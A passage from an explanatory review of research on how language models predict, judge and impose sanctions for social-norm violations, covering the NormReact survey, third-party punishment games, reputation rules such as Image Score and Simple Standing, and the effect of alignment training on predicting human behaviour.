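All four models also rated behaviour as less acceptable than the survey's participants did, by 0.19 to 0.64 points on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. The models therefore show some harshness in recognising norms, even when they aren't asked about sanctions.

### What six models expected people to do

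Rai and colleagues gave the NormReact survey to six models. Three were commercial (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5), and three were open models that the researchers could run on their own hardware (GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 12B). Each was the latest of its family at the time, but developers have since released newer models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, and the results may not hold for those.

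The models predicted sanctions in many cases where the human raters expected people to do nothing. They chose gossip and verbal confrontation too often for every kind of observer. Like the human raters, though, the commercial models and GPT-OSS predicted inaction more often when the observer was a stranger, so most of the models reproduced at least part of the human pattern.

The models were furthest off on gossip. The open models over-predicted it by up to 66% for coworkers and acquaintances, though the wording doesn't make clear whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. Either way, they treated gossip as the normal response to a violation, while the human raters saw it as one of several responses.

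When the question changed from what observers would do to what they should do, the models went from predicting gossip to recommending verbal confrontation. The human raters also disapproved of gossip, but they favoured restraint for both questions. Rai and colleagues describe the models' shift as an escalation from indirect to direct sanctioning. That may be too harsh, because "verbal confrontation" covers anything from shouting at Tom in front of the department to asking him over coffee why he left Anita's name off. A model that recommends confrontation may only be repeating the familiar advice to raise a problem with the person instead of talking behind their back. It would still overestimate how often people think an onlooker should say anything.

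### Emotions the models left out

The commercial models predicted shame and guilt in violators at rates fairly close to people's. Human raters chose shame about 19% of the time, compared with 13% to 17% for the commercial models. They chose guilt about 22% of the time, compared with 19% to 27% for those models. The open models predicted both emotions more often, with 24% to 28% for shame and 28% to 32% for guilt.

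The models were much further off about observers. Human raters thought people close to the violator would often feel ashamed or guilty themselves. These two emotions made up about 19% of the responses for strong ties and 9% for strangers, while the models put them at only 4% to 11% for strong ties and close to zero for everybody else. In Tom's case, the models would probably miss the embarrassment of the friend who had recommended him for the job, or the shame his brother feels when he hears about it.

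Rai and colleagues argue that such feelings lead people to mediate, make amends to the victim, or talk to the violator privately. If they are right, a model that leaves out these emotions will also underestimate how often the people around a violator try to repair the damage.

The models expected too much hostility from observers. Open models over-predicted anger by up to 27% and disgust by up to 16%, while commercial models over-predicted contempt from weak ties and strangers by up to 18%. People expected about as much compassion at every social distance, but most of the models expected less from more distant observers, although GPT-5.2 and Gemini expected more from strangers than from weak ties.

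Anger, contempt and disgust were also more strongly correlated in the models' answers than in people's. This would matter for predicting sanctions, because anger and disgust were linked to different punishments in the Dutch diaries. But part of the contrast may come from how Rai and colleagues calculated the correlations. For people, they used individual raters' answers, which also reflect differences between raters, while each model gave a single set of answers per scenario.

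### From anger to punishment

Rai and colleagues also looked at how the chance of a sanction rises with the strength of an observer's emotions. In the human answers, it rose gradually. For several models, it rose steeply and was nearly certain at only moderate emotion, especially for weak ties and strangers. On this evidence, these models predict that somewhat annoyed observers will act, even though people often expect such observers to do nothing.

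A model's curve can also look steep because one model is being compared with a group. Suppose five raters each think a stranger will speak up once the stranger's anger reaches a certain level on a five-point scale. The first rater puts that level at 1, the second at 2, and so on up to 5. Each rater's view is all-or-nothing, yet the share who expect a sanction rises gradually, from 20% at level 1 to 100% at level 5. A single model that agreed with the middle rater would jump from 0% to 100% at level 3. It would look rigid next to the group, even though it was no more rigid than any single rater.

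The models' ratings of how strong an emotion would be varied less than people's. Human ratings were spread evenly across the scale, while the models' ratings clustered around the middle. We would expect this if a model answers like one typical respondent. Staying near the typical answer raised a model's score on Strimling and colleagues' test, but it lowers the score on NormReact, which compares the model with people who disagree with one another.

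### Similar scores, opposite errors

On strangers, Claude had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.73, while Llama had a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.96. These give F1 scores of 0.76 and 0.80, and the researchers report no significant difference between them.

The figures are almost certainly for predicting whether observers will feel anger, contempt or disgust, because they appear in a discussion of emotional reactions and are far above the models' average F1 of 0.48 for predicting what strangers would do. However, Rai and colleagues also use them to comment on how readily the models predict that strangers will intervene.

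Recall divided by precision is the number of positive predictions a model makes for each positive label. It is 0.91 for Claude and 1.39 for Llama. The table shows what this means for every 100 cases where, according to the human label, a stranger would feel one of the three hostile emotions.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile reactions predicted | 91 | 139 |
| Of these, correct | 73 | 96 |
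| Of these, false alarms | 18 | 43 |
| Hostile reactions missed | 27 | 4 |

Llama therefore predicts hostility from strangers far too often, and Claude predicts it slightly too rarely. Across the six models, the overall pattern is that models expect a harsher world than people do, but this doesn't hold for every model on every question. These figures also cover only what strangers would feel, not what they would do.

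### Does prediction really get worse with distance?

The six models' average F1 in predicting what observers would do was 0.80 for strong ties, 0.70 for weak ties and 0.48 for strangers. Rai and colleagues conclude that strangers' behaviour is substantially harder to predict, probably because people mostly expect strangers to do nothing.

Another passage in the paper, which compares what observers would do with what they should do, gives different averages for what they would do, 0.69 for strong ties and 0.56 for weak ties. Both passages refer to the same figure panel, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The scores fall with distance in both versions, but the exact values are uncertain until the researchers clear this up.

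Even the fall in F1 is weak evidence that models understand strangers less well, because F1 also tends to fall when sanctions are rarer. The table compares the higher set of averages with two predictors that don't use the scenarios. One always answers "sanction", and the other does so at random, 80% of the time for strong and weak ties and 60% for strangers. Both calculations assume that inaction is as common in the labels as in the raters' individual answers, and they leave out the few raters who chose praise.

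| Observer | Average F1 of the six models | Always "sanction" | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong tie | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Weak tie | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Stranger | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.48 |

The models' average score falls by 0.32 from strong ties to strangers, and that of the predictor that always answers "sanction" falls by 0.31. Almost all of the models' drop could therefore come from sanctions being rarer among strangers.

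A model could apparently get these scores by knowing roughly how often each kind of observer reacts, even if it couldn't tell which violations they react to. The random predictor's rates are invented to fit the models' scores, but they aren't extreme.

This doesn't prove that the models lack that ability. The labels are majority votes, which usually make sanctions rarer when most people expect inaction. If only 30% of the labels for strangers were sanctions, always answering "sanction" would score 0.46, slightly below the average model. For strong ties, the majority vote has the opposite effect and makes the models look worse. Unreliable labels also lower the score of even a very good predictor. But the F1 scores can't show how well the models predict sanctions for individual violations unless they are compared with the scores of simple rules, such as always answering "sanction".

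Rai and colleagues also found wider confidence intervals for the models than for people, particularly on strangers, and took this as a sign that the models are less consistent. Sample size is a simpler explanation. The human figure is based on about three times as many answers as a model gives if it answers once per text. Strangers also have fewer labelled sanctions, which makes F1 less stable for any predictor.

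The models did worse at judging what observers should do, with an average F1 of 0.62 for strong ties and 0.46 for weak ties. The researchers take this to mean that models are better at learning what people do than at representing what people think others ought to do. This is hard to reconcile with Strimling and colleagues' results, because models there estimated the appropriateness of acts extremely well, and appropriateness depends on what people ought to do. The models may have difficulty only with judging observers, since they favour speaking up more than people do. The lower scores could also be another effect of how common sanctions are, if people endorse sanctions less often than they expect them.

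### Comparing the two abilities in the same models

Models outperformed 96% or more of participants on norms and reached an F1 of 0.48 on sanctions, but these results are not comparable enough to show that models understand norms but not sanctions. The two studies had no model in common. Strimling and colleagues used short phrases about behaviour in a familiar setting and scored models' estimates against an average of about 40 ratings. Rai and colleagues used situations from Reddit that often involve competing obligations, and scored yes-or-no answers against the majority of a handful of raters.

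The difference in prompts may matter most. Strimling and colleagues asked models for the average answer, while Rai and colleagues gave them the survey itself. The survey allows only one response, so it can't record a model's estimate that, for example, 40% of strangers would react. Researchers could make the tests comparable by asking models what percentage of strangers would react and scoring their answers against the measured percentage.

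However, having to choose one response can't easily explain why the models predicted too many sanctions from strangers. Doing nothing was the most common human answer there, so a model that always named the most likely reaction should have predicted inaction more often than people did. Rai and colleagues didn't test other wordings, though they expect their results to hold up.

NormReact allows a fairer comparison because the researchers also asked the models how wrong each act was. The scenarios, raters and models are therefore the same for predicting sanctions and recognising norms.

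| Models | How wrong they rated the acts, compared with people | How they expected observers to react, compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro | About the same | Too much gossip, verbal confrontation and contempt |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Less wrong | Too much gossip, verbal confrontation and contempt, but slightly too few hostile strangers |
| GPT-OSS, Llama and Gemma | More wrong | Too much gossip, verbal confrontation, anger and disgust |

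The paper describes the commercial models as a group for gossip, confrontation and contempt, so these errors may not be equally large in all three. But the table suggests that the six models' errors have more than one source. The open models rated the acts as worse than people did, which alone could lead them to predict more punishment. They may have misjudged the norm but made a reasonable prediction about its enforcement given that judgment. Claude rated the acts more leniently and also missed more of the strangers' hostility, which fits the same explanation.

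GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro are the best evidence that a model can recognise norms without predicting sanctions accurately. Their ratings of wrongness were similar to people's, but they were among the models that predicted too many sanctions. Rai and colleagues also found that the models' predictions of a sanction rose more steeply than people's with how wrong an act seemed, as they did with the strength of an observer's emotions. So when a model and a person rate an act as equally wrong, the model may still be more likely to predict a punishment. This difference could again come partly from comparing one respondent with a group.

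Matching people's average wrongness rating is also a weak test of recognition, because a model could match it while rating some acts wrong that people find acceptable, and the reverse. It might then predict sanctions that people didn't expect for the acts it mistakenly rated wrong. Researchers could rule this out by scoring enforcement predictions only on scenarios where the model and the raters agree that somebody did wrong. If GPT-5.2 and Gemini still predicted too much punishment in those scenarios, errors in recognising the norm would not explain it.

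### Do models lack a concept, or are their numbers off?

Rai and colleagues conclude not only that models expect too much punishment, but also that current models lack three things. The first is the concept of conditional preferences, the idea that people decide whether to sanction based on what they think others do and expect. The second is a sense that the right to step in depends on how close somebody is to the violator. The third is the distinction between what people expect observers to do and what they think observers ought to do.

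A simpler reading is that models have learned these patterns but are poorly calibrated, so their estimates vary in the right direction but are too high or too low. In NormReact, people expected a response other than inaction 78% of the time for strong ties, 62% for weak ties and 40% for strangers. Suppose one model's figures were 95%, 85% and 65%. These would be too high, but lowering each by about 20 points would correct most of the error. If a second model predicted 85% for all three, it would have missed the effect of social distance, and lowering every estimate by the same amount would not correct that.

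On social distance, at least four of the six models look more like the first of these than the second, since they moved towards inaction when the observer was a stranger. The models also changed their answers when asked what should happen instead of what would happen. People disagree with the way the answers changed, but we would not expect a model with no grasp of the difference to change them. "Lack" is therefore too strong a word for these two claims.

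Research on norm recognition shows that a model can rank acts well by acceptability and still give inaccurate numbers, which is another reason to take calibration seriously. Among the models that Strimling and colleagues tested, GPT-5's estimates followed the differences between scenarios most closely, explaining 91% of the variance, yet they were further from the true averages than GPT-4.5's. Claude Sonnet 4's estimates clustered at a few values, such as 2.35 and 7.85, which limited their precision. In the 90-society study, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling say that the models may have underestimated cultural differences because they lacked information, the prompts failed to draw it out, or the models were poorly calibrated. Any of these problems could also have affected NormReact's results.

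Calibration doesn't explain every error, though. The models predicted almost no shame or guilt for coworkers and strangers, even though people expected some. Lowering every estimate of punishment would not correct this, so the models seem to have failed to learn the pattern, or at least fail to express it when they answer a survey.

NormReact can't confirm or refute the claim about conditional preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, Bicchieri treats norms as equilibria supported by self-fulfilling expectations. If every teammate expects the others to object when somebody takes credit for Anita's work, each can object without being the only one, and their objections confirm what everyone expected, but if they all expect silence, each has a reason to stay silent.

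To test whether a model understands this, researchers would have to change what the observers expect and keep everything else the same, including what Tom does and who is in the room. In one version of the story, Tom's teammates have always spoken up about stolen credit, and they think less of anyone who doesn't. In the other, people have taken credit for each other's work for years without anyone objecting. A model that understands conditional preferences should predict far more confrontation in the first version, while a model that treats punishment as an automatic response to wrongdoing would give the same answer for both. NormReact doesn't include paired scenarios like these.

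## How do models judge and punish when they are the onlookers themselves?

NormReact has models predict what other people would do about a violation. In other experiments, the model itself sees somebody behave badly and decides whether to punish them. Many models punish more readily than people do and give less weight to what punishing costs them. Their judgments of reputation seem milder, at least towards people who help wrongdoers.

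### A game in which punishing has a price

Economists study enforcement by outsiders with the third-party punishment game. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested 1,159 people and 4,068 model agents on a version of it. Two players earn 30 points together, and one of them divides the points. The split ranges from even (15:15) to 20:10 in the divider's favour. An onlooker with 10 points can accept the split or pay to cut the divider's earnings to zero. The price varies from 0 to 9 points, and the other player's share stays the same either way. The six splits and ten prices make 60 rounds, each with new, anonymous players.

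About the only reason for an onlooker to pay to punish the divider is a belief that somebody who acted unfairly should suffer for it. An onlooker who cared only about points would never pay, and neither would one who wanted the two players to end up more equal. Punishing a 16:14 split leaves the players with 0 and 14 points, which widens the gap between them from 2 points to 14, and punishing a 20:10 split keeps the gap at 10. The onlooker also never meets the divider again, so it gains nothing if the divider learns a lesson.

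Four models (GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1) each played 1,017 agents. Each agent's prompt described a character to play, called a persona, with the age, gender and questionnaire scores of one human participant.

All four models punished more often than people did. After allowing for the split and the price, o3-mini's odds of punishing were 11.7 times a person's, GPT-3.5's were 34.8 times and DeepSeek-R1's were 44.9 times. If a person had a 30% chance of punishing in some round, o3-mini's chance would be about 83%.

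People punished more as the split became more unequal, whereas the models' punishment jumped between 15:15 and 16:14 and stayed high through 20:10, as if they were following a rule to punish any unequal split. Part of this contrast may again come from comparing one model with many people, who each have their own threshold for punishing. The 1,017 personas should reduce this problem, but they may not each give the model a different threshold.

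The price of punishing also had less effect on the models than on people, and GPT-3.5 even punished more as the price went up. The human participants punished less when it became expensive, even though each point was worth only a hundredth of a yuan to them. The models win or lose nothing in the game, which may be the only reason the price affected them less. The difference would still matter to anyone who uses models to simulate human onlookers, who do have something to lose.

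### Does reporting anger lead to punishment?

After seeing each split, participants rated how pleasant they felt and how worked up they were, on scales from −100 to 100. After unfair splits, the models' ratings were 19 to 48 points more negative than people's. For three of the models, the ratings were also more closely tied to the decision to punish than people's were. The correlation between pleasantness and punishment, with the price held constant, was −0.19 for people, −0.44 for DeepSeek-V3, −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.73 for o3-mini. For GPT-3.5 it was −0.10, and that model gave negative ratings even after fair splits.

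Because a correlation doesn't show whether the reported feeling affects the decision, Liu and colleagues ran the game again without the emotion questions. Both people and models punished less. The questions raised punishment about as much in o3-mini as in people, and more in GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. People who rated their emotions also punished more than people who answered a maths question on the same kind of grid, so the extra task alone doesn't explain the effect in people.

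Liu and colleagues argue that this experiment rules out the possibility that models merely inherited the link between emotion and punishment from their training text. But that text includes people saying they would be angry and would therefore punish, and a model that has just answered the emotion question with "−80" may punish because the two answers fit together. The experiment shows that asking about emotion changes what models do, but not that the question brings out an emotional state.

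NormReact includes questions about both emotions and behaviour. After predicting that a coworker would feel contempt for Tom, a model may be more likely to predict that the coworker will act on that contempt. Researchers could test this by asking about behaviour alone.

### Other models and other games

*Outraged AI* tested models dating from January 2024 to May 2025, which their developers have since replaced. The closest follow-ups use different models or different games, and their results make the overall findings less clear-cut.

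*Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used nearly the same game with five models and 54 people. DeepSeek-V3 again punished unfair splits at almost any cost. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o punished about as often on average as people did, and Qwen-2.5, a small open model, rarely punished at all. Two of the researchers also worked on *Outraged AI*, so this isn't an independent replication. Even so, GPT-3.5 looks much harsher than people in *Outraged AI* and about the same as them here, so the prompts, the personas or the human samples must account for much of the result.

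A model's readiness to punish may also depend on whether it reasons before it answers. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compares ordinary models with reasoning models, which produce intermediate steps before answering. In its third-party game, everyone starts with 100 points. Player B takes points from player C, gaining 30 while C loses 50, and the model can give up 6 points to take 30 away from B. In a second game, the model is the victim. It has given its partner 50 points and received nothing back, and it can again give up 6 points to take 30 away from the partner. The table shows how often each model punished in 100 trials.

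| Model | Punished as an outsider | Punished as the victim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98 | 13 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 59 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 81 | 74 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95 | 90 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 100 | 79 |

Reasoning made the OpenAI and Google models less willing to punish as outsiders, but made DeepSeek's model and Claude 3.7 Sonnet more willing. The common summary that reasoning makes models less punitive therefore holds for only two of the four families. Reasoning reduced cooperation in all four, and Li and Shirado suggest that o1 stops giving up points for other people's benefit, whether by sharing them or by enforcing a norm.

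More surprisingly, none of these models punished more often as a victim than as an outsider, and GPT-4o punished far less. In the Dutch diaries, victims were much more likely than onlookers to act on the urge to punish. The two games involve different offences (taking somebody's points is worse than failing to return a favour), which may explain part of the gap. But if GPT-4o assumed that people behave as it does, it would wrongly expect an onlooker to be more likely than Anita to object when Tom takes credit for her work.

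In both games, the prompt always listed punishment as option A and doing nothing as option B. This order could have greatly affected the models' choices. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested twelve open models in several economic games and found that swapping the order of two options lowered one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points.

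How the onlooker is described also affects whether it punishes. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025), GPT-4o agents watched someone keep all of a $10 endowment instead of sharing it, and could pay $2 to take $6 away from that person. Without personas, every agent paid. With personas, 64.8% paid when a future partner would learn of their decision and 48.9% paid when it stayed private, which suggests some sensitivity to their own reputation.

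Cross and colleagues consider the personas necessary for reproducing the variety among people. But alongside the personas, they also prompted each agent to describe its approach to fairness "vs maximizing your own payoff", which presents keeping the money as a respectable choice. GPT-4o punished in 13% to 100% of cases, depending on its role, persona and audience, so it doesn't have a single level of punitiveness that one game could measure.

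### Newer evidence from groups

More recent experiments use a public goods game, in which each member of a group decides how much to pay into a pot that the whole group shares. Members can then pay to take points away from one another. They aren't outsiders, since a member who pays in too little costs the others money, but the game shows whom models choose to punish.

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), models often punished the members who had contributed the most. They did this in the first round, before anyone had punished them, so revenge can't explain it. A larger model, with 32 billion parameters, mostly punished low contributors instead. Punishment didn't raise contributions at any model size, although that is its usual purpose.

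Bin Tareaf has newer evidence on whether models respond to the cost of punishing. In the ultimatum game, one player offers the other part of 100 points, and the other can reject the offer so that neither gets anything. A player who rejects a low offer gives up points to punish the player who made it. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that rejecting earned 40 points, which made it profitable to reject any offer below 40. Of the twelve models, only the one trained in reasoning rejected offers up to that threshold. Two adjusted partway, two moved in the wrong direction, and three had no clear cut-off. Liu and colleagues likewise found their reasoning models more sensitive to cost than the others.

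The description of models as strict enforcers of fairness fits several well-known commercial models from 2024 and 2025, but it fits many small open models poorly. It isn't safe to assume that it fits the current generation without testing.

### Image Score and Simple Standing

Taking away points is an unusual sanction. More often, people think less of somebody and stop helping them, which is the kind of reputational cost that Tom would face at work. Theorists study this as indirect reciprocity, in which you help me and a third person later helps you because they have heard that you are helpful. For this to work, people need a rule for deciding whose reputation is good.

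The difficult cases involve someone who refuses to help a person with a bad reputation. Suppose Tom's colleagues all know that he stole Anita's analysis, and he asks Priya to help him finish a presentation. She refuses because of what he did. Two rules lead to different judgments of her.

- Under Image Score, helping is good and refusing is bad, whoever the other person is. Priya's reputation is now bad.
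- Under Simple Standing, refusing is bad only if the other person's reputation is good. Tom's isn't, so Priya keeps her good name.

The next day Priya asks Leo for help, and Leo only helps people with good reputations. Under Image Score he turns her down, which gives him a bad reputation too. One theft has damaged three reputations, two of them belonging to people who only refused to help someone with a bad reputation. Under Simple Standing Priya keeps her good reputation, so Leo helps her and only Tom's reputation is damaged. Image Score in effect penalizes people for imposing a sanction, while Simple Standing does not.

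If Priya had helped Tom, that would have counted as good under both rules, but not under two stricter ones. The table shows the judgment under each rule for the four possible cases.

| Rule | Helps a good person | Refuses a good person | Helps a bad person | Refuses a bad person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image Score | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple Standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |
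| Stern-Judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |

### Which rules do models apply?

*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on cases like Priya's. Its 43,200 prompts came from five templates and varied in the names, the kind of help and the reputation of the person who needed it. The model had to label the person who gave or refused help as "good" or "bad".

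All the models except Llama 2 7B, an old, small model, approved of helping a good person and disapproved of refusing to. They disagreed about people with bad reputations. Most approved of helping them, but some condemned refusing, which matches the Image Score rule, while others accepted it, which matches Simple Standing. In most families, newer and larger models were closer to Simple Standing. Among the exceptions, Gemma 2 27B leaned partly towards Shunning, Llama 3.3 70B came close to Stern-Judging, and Grok 2 followed no clear rule. Details that are not part of any of these rules also changed the verdicts, including the names of the people involved and, more strongly, the kind of help needed.

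Pires and colleagues then simulated a population of 100 in which everyone adopted a model's verdicts. Helping took one unit from the helper and gave the other person five, and members tended to copy whoever was doing well. When everyone agreed on everyone's reputation, people helped in about 96% of encounters under Stern-Judging, 75% under Simple Standing, 51% under Image Score and 24% under Shunning.

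The order changes when people form their own opinions. Suppose Priya refuses to help Tom because she thinks he is a thief, and Leo hasn't heard about it. Under Stern-Judging, Priya thinks her refusal was right but Leo thinks it was wrong, so they now disagree about Priya too, and then about anyone who deals with her. In the simulation, cooperation under Llama 3.3's verdicts fell almost to zero. Image Score ignores Tom's reputation, which stops such disagreements from spreading, and it kept cooperation at a moderate level.

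The models above are also out of date. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, tested two newer ones, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a three-player game in which each player can pay into a common pot or hold back. They called the actions X and Y so that words such as "cooperate" wouldn't suggest the answer. By default, both models followed a rule close to Image Score, approving of players who paid in and disapproving of those who didn't, almost regardless of the other players' reputations.

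In one version of the background information they then gave the models, the researchers explained that the aim was to find a rule that sustains cooperation and resists freeloaders, and that holding back is sometimes acceptable. The models became more willing to approve of holding back, mainly when both of the other players had bad reputations. When only one did, they approved in a minority of cases. According to the researchers' mathematical analysis, the most robust rules require a good player to hold back even when only one of the others has a bad reputation, and they conclude that current models are "overly forgiving".

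That conclusion seems hard to reconcile with models that punish a 16:14 split at almost any price. Some of the conflict disappears because Wei and colleagues measured the models' forgiveness against the rules that do best in theory. Neither they nor Pires and colleagues asked people to judge the same cases. People might also hesitate to approve of holding back when one of the other players has a good reputation, because it takes money from an innocent person as well as a guilty one.

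A model that follows Image Score condemns Priya for refusing to help Tom, though many people might applaud her refusal, and it approves of anyone who goes on helping him. The same model could punish Tom harshly when it has a button that fines him, yet also judge a colleague harshly for sanctioning him by withholding help. The form of the sanction apparently has a large effect on these models' judgments.

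### Do models expect harsh reactions because they would react harshly?

Models expect more sanctions than people do, and some also impose more. These findings might be related if a model predicts what Tom's teammates will do by producing its own reaction and attributing it to them, which psychologists call projection.

If that were true, the models that punish most in games should also overestimate other people's sanctions most. Rai and colleagues measured predictions without running a punishment game, while Liu, Cross, Li and their colleagues ran games on models that aren't among the six in NormReact, so their results can't be combined to check this correlation.

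A proper check would need many more than six models. With six, a correlation has to reach about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, compared with about 0.44 with twenty. Models from the same family are also too similar to count as separate cases.

Even a strong correlation between how much a model punishes and how much punishment it expects would not show that one causes the other, since training text full of outrage could increase both. Changing one tendency and measuring the other would give better evidence. For example, researchers could train a model to let small offences go in games, then ask it how people respond to small offences. If its predictions also became milder, projection would be a much more convincing explanation.

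The little evidence on whether models project their own judgements onto observers is indirect and mixed. Claude Opus 4.5 gave mild ratings of wrongness and of strangers' hostility, as we would expect if it were lenient and projected its own view. But the commercial models as a group, Claude included, still predicted too much gossip and confrontation. The models also favoured confrontation when asked what observers should do, but gossip when asked to predict what observers would do. This counts against projection, because the "should" answers are the closest NormReact comes to measuring a model's own view, and a model that simply projected that view would have given the same answer to both questions.

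It's also unclear which reaction a model would project. GPT-4o almost always punished when it was an outsider but rarely when it was the victim, and adding a persona cut its punishment rate by a third or more.

Punishing in a game is a different task from predicting what people do. A model could fine every unfair divider and still correctly predict that most people wouldn't. The games also leave out most of what holds real onlookers back. The divider can't retaliate, nobody will think the onlooker rude, and there is no one else who might step in. The onlooker must either punish or do nothing, even if they would rather have a quiet word with the divider. If a model punishes every time in these games, that is little evidence of what it would predict a passenger on a railway platform in Cologne would do.

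Liu and colleagues' game would, however, be a good test of projection, because we already know how often people punished at each of the 60 combinations of split and price. Researchers could have a model play the game and, in a separate conversation, estimate what percentage of people would punish in each round. If the model projects its own behavior onto people, its estimates should jump at 16:14, as its own punishment does. If it can predict how people behave, its estimates should rise gradually as the split becomes more unequal and fall as the price goes up, even if the model itself still punishes every unequal split.

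## Does alignment training give models their expectations about enforcement?

Alignment training probably isn't the main source of what models expect to happen after a violation, but nobody has tested this directly. The closest evidence comes from studies that compare base models with their aligned versions on other kinds of human behaviour. These studies show that alignment training changes how well a model predicts people, sometimes by a lot. None shows that it makes a model expect more punishment, and one gives a reason to think it would make a model expect less.

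### What each stage of training can teach

Suppose Tom asks a chat assistant whether to admit that Anita wrote the analysis. During preference training, a model writes two answers to a question like this, and a human rater, or another model applying written principles, chooses the better one. Developers then adjust the model so that answers like the chosen one become more likely. The rater may choose an answer because it is kind, clear or honest, but never finds out what happened in Tom's office. An answer warning that Tom's teammates will shun him therefore gets the same reward whether or not they would have.

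Alignment training can still teach a model something about enforcement. Raters know how offices work and may reject a far-fetched prediction, and the example answers used for fine-tuning may include advice about how other people will react. But the model learns only what the writers and raters find plausible.

Pretraining text describes what happens after people break norms. Novels, advice columns, court reports and forum posts recount who stopped speaking to whom, who complained to the boss, and who got away with it. These accounts probably make violations look more eventful than they are, and models can learn this kind of distortion. *Instructed to Bias* (2023), a study of biases in aligned models, cites earlier work in which pretrained models favoured infrequent actions over common ones.

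### Three hypotheses

There are at least three explanations for why models might expect too much punishment, and each predicts a different result from comparing a base model with its aligned version.

- The expectations come from pretraining and survive alignment training. The base model and the aligned version should then make much the same mistakes.
- Alignment training adds them. The base model's predictions should then be close to people's, and only the aligned version should predict too many sanctions.
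- Alignment training bends them towards what people endorse. The aligned version's answers about what observers would do should then be closer to what people think observers should do.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, argue that alignment training bends predictions of human behaviour in general. They explain this with a formula for the result of preference training:

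p_aligned(x) ∝ p_base(x) × exp(r(x) / β)

Here p_base(x) is the probability that the base model gives to an answer x, and r(x) is the reward for that answer. A smaller β lets training move the model further from the base model. We divide each result by the sum of all the results so that the probabilities add up to 100%. The formula describes training that reaches the best possible trade-off between earning reward and staying close to the base model, so real models will follow it only roughly.

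The table applies it, with invented numbers, to what one of Tom's coworkers might do. In the third column, r/β is 1 for confronting Tom, 0 for doing nothing, −1 for gossiping and −0.5 for staying away. In the last column, the values for confronting him and doing nothing swap places.

| Coworker's reaction | Base model | After rewarding speaking up | After rewarding restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40% | 40% | 76% |
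| Gossip | 35% | 13% | 9% |
| Confront verbally | 15% | 41% | 11% |
| Stay away | 10% | 6% | 4% |

Whether this kind of training makes predictions harsher or milder depends on what the raters approve of. When they reward speaking up, the total probability of a sanction stays at 60%, but open confrontation largely replaces gossip. NormReact's yes-or-no task would not detect that change. Gossip falls whether or not raters reward speaking up, because hardly anyone endorses it.

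### Predicting people in strategic games

Shapira and colleagues tested their idea on 120 pairs of models from 23 families. Each pair consisted of a base model and an aligned version from the same developer. The models predicted 10,050 decisions by human participants in four kinds of game.

| Game | What the participant decided | Decisions | Comparisons won by base models | Won by aligned models |
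|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Whether to accept a proposed split of money | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | Whether to buy a product after a seller's message about its quality, over 20 rounds | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | Whether to accept a price, reject it or deal with somebody else | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated two-player games | Whether to cooperate with, or give way to, the same partner over 10 rounds | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |
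| Total | | 10,050 | 213 | 22 |

In these games, people respond to how the other player has treated them. A player whose partner betrayed them may retaliate in the next round. A buyer who has paid for three bad products may stop believing the seller, and any future sales the seller loses as a result are a reputational cost.

Each prompt gave the rules and everything that had happened so far, then ended with an unfinished line of structured data in which the next word had to be the decision. The researchers read off the probability the model gave each possible word, rather than having it write an answer. If it gave "accept" 54% and "reject" 36%, with the rest going to irrelevant words, its predicted chance of acceptance was 54/90, or 60%. This method works equally well for aligned models and for base models, which often ignore instructions. In each pair of models, the one whose predictions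 correlated more strongly with people's decisions won the comparison.

Base models kept their advantage when both kinds of model received the same prompt format. In the main comparison, base models received plain text and aligned models received the chat format their developers had trained them on, which could have favoured the base models. When both received plain text, base models won 5.0 comparisons for every one they lost. When both received the chat format, which the base models had never been trained on, the ratio was 5.3. The wording of the task also made little difference. Even when the prompt explicitly asked what a human would do, base models won 105 comparisons and lost 3.

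The results reversed when the players had no history. On 2,416 games that people played only once, aligned models won 57 comparisons and lost 14. They also won 62 to 28 on choices between two lotteries, which involve no other player. The same reversal happened within the longer games. In the first round of bargaining, aligned models won 61 to 32, but from the second round on, base models won 82 to 4.

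Damage to the models' knowledge of people can't alone explain these reversals, because it would have made the aligned models worse at everything. In one-shot games, people's choices were fairly close to the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone, and aligned models' predictions were closer to it than base models' were. Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment training moves predictions towards what people ought to do, which makes them more accurate when people do roughly that and less accurate when people bluff, retaliate or hold grudges.

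The score of 213 to 22 makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The researchers excluded more than half of the 480 possible comparisons (120 model pairs in four kinds of game). They dropped comparisons where either model put too little probability on the possible decisions, or where neither predicted people reasonably well. The result held when they made these rules stricter or looser. But 97 of the 235 remaining comparisons come from the Qwen family, and related models are likely to make similar errors. The human players' opponents were also language models, or followed strategies taken from one, though participants didn't know this for certain.

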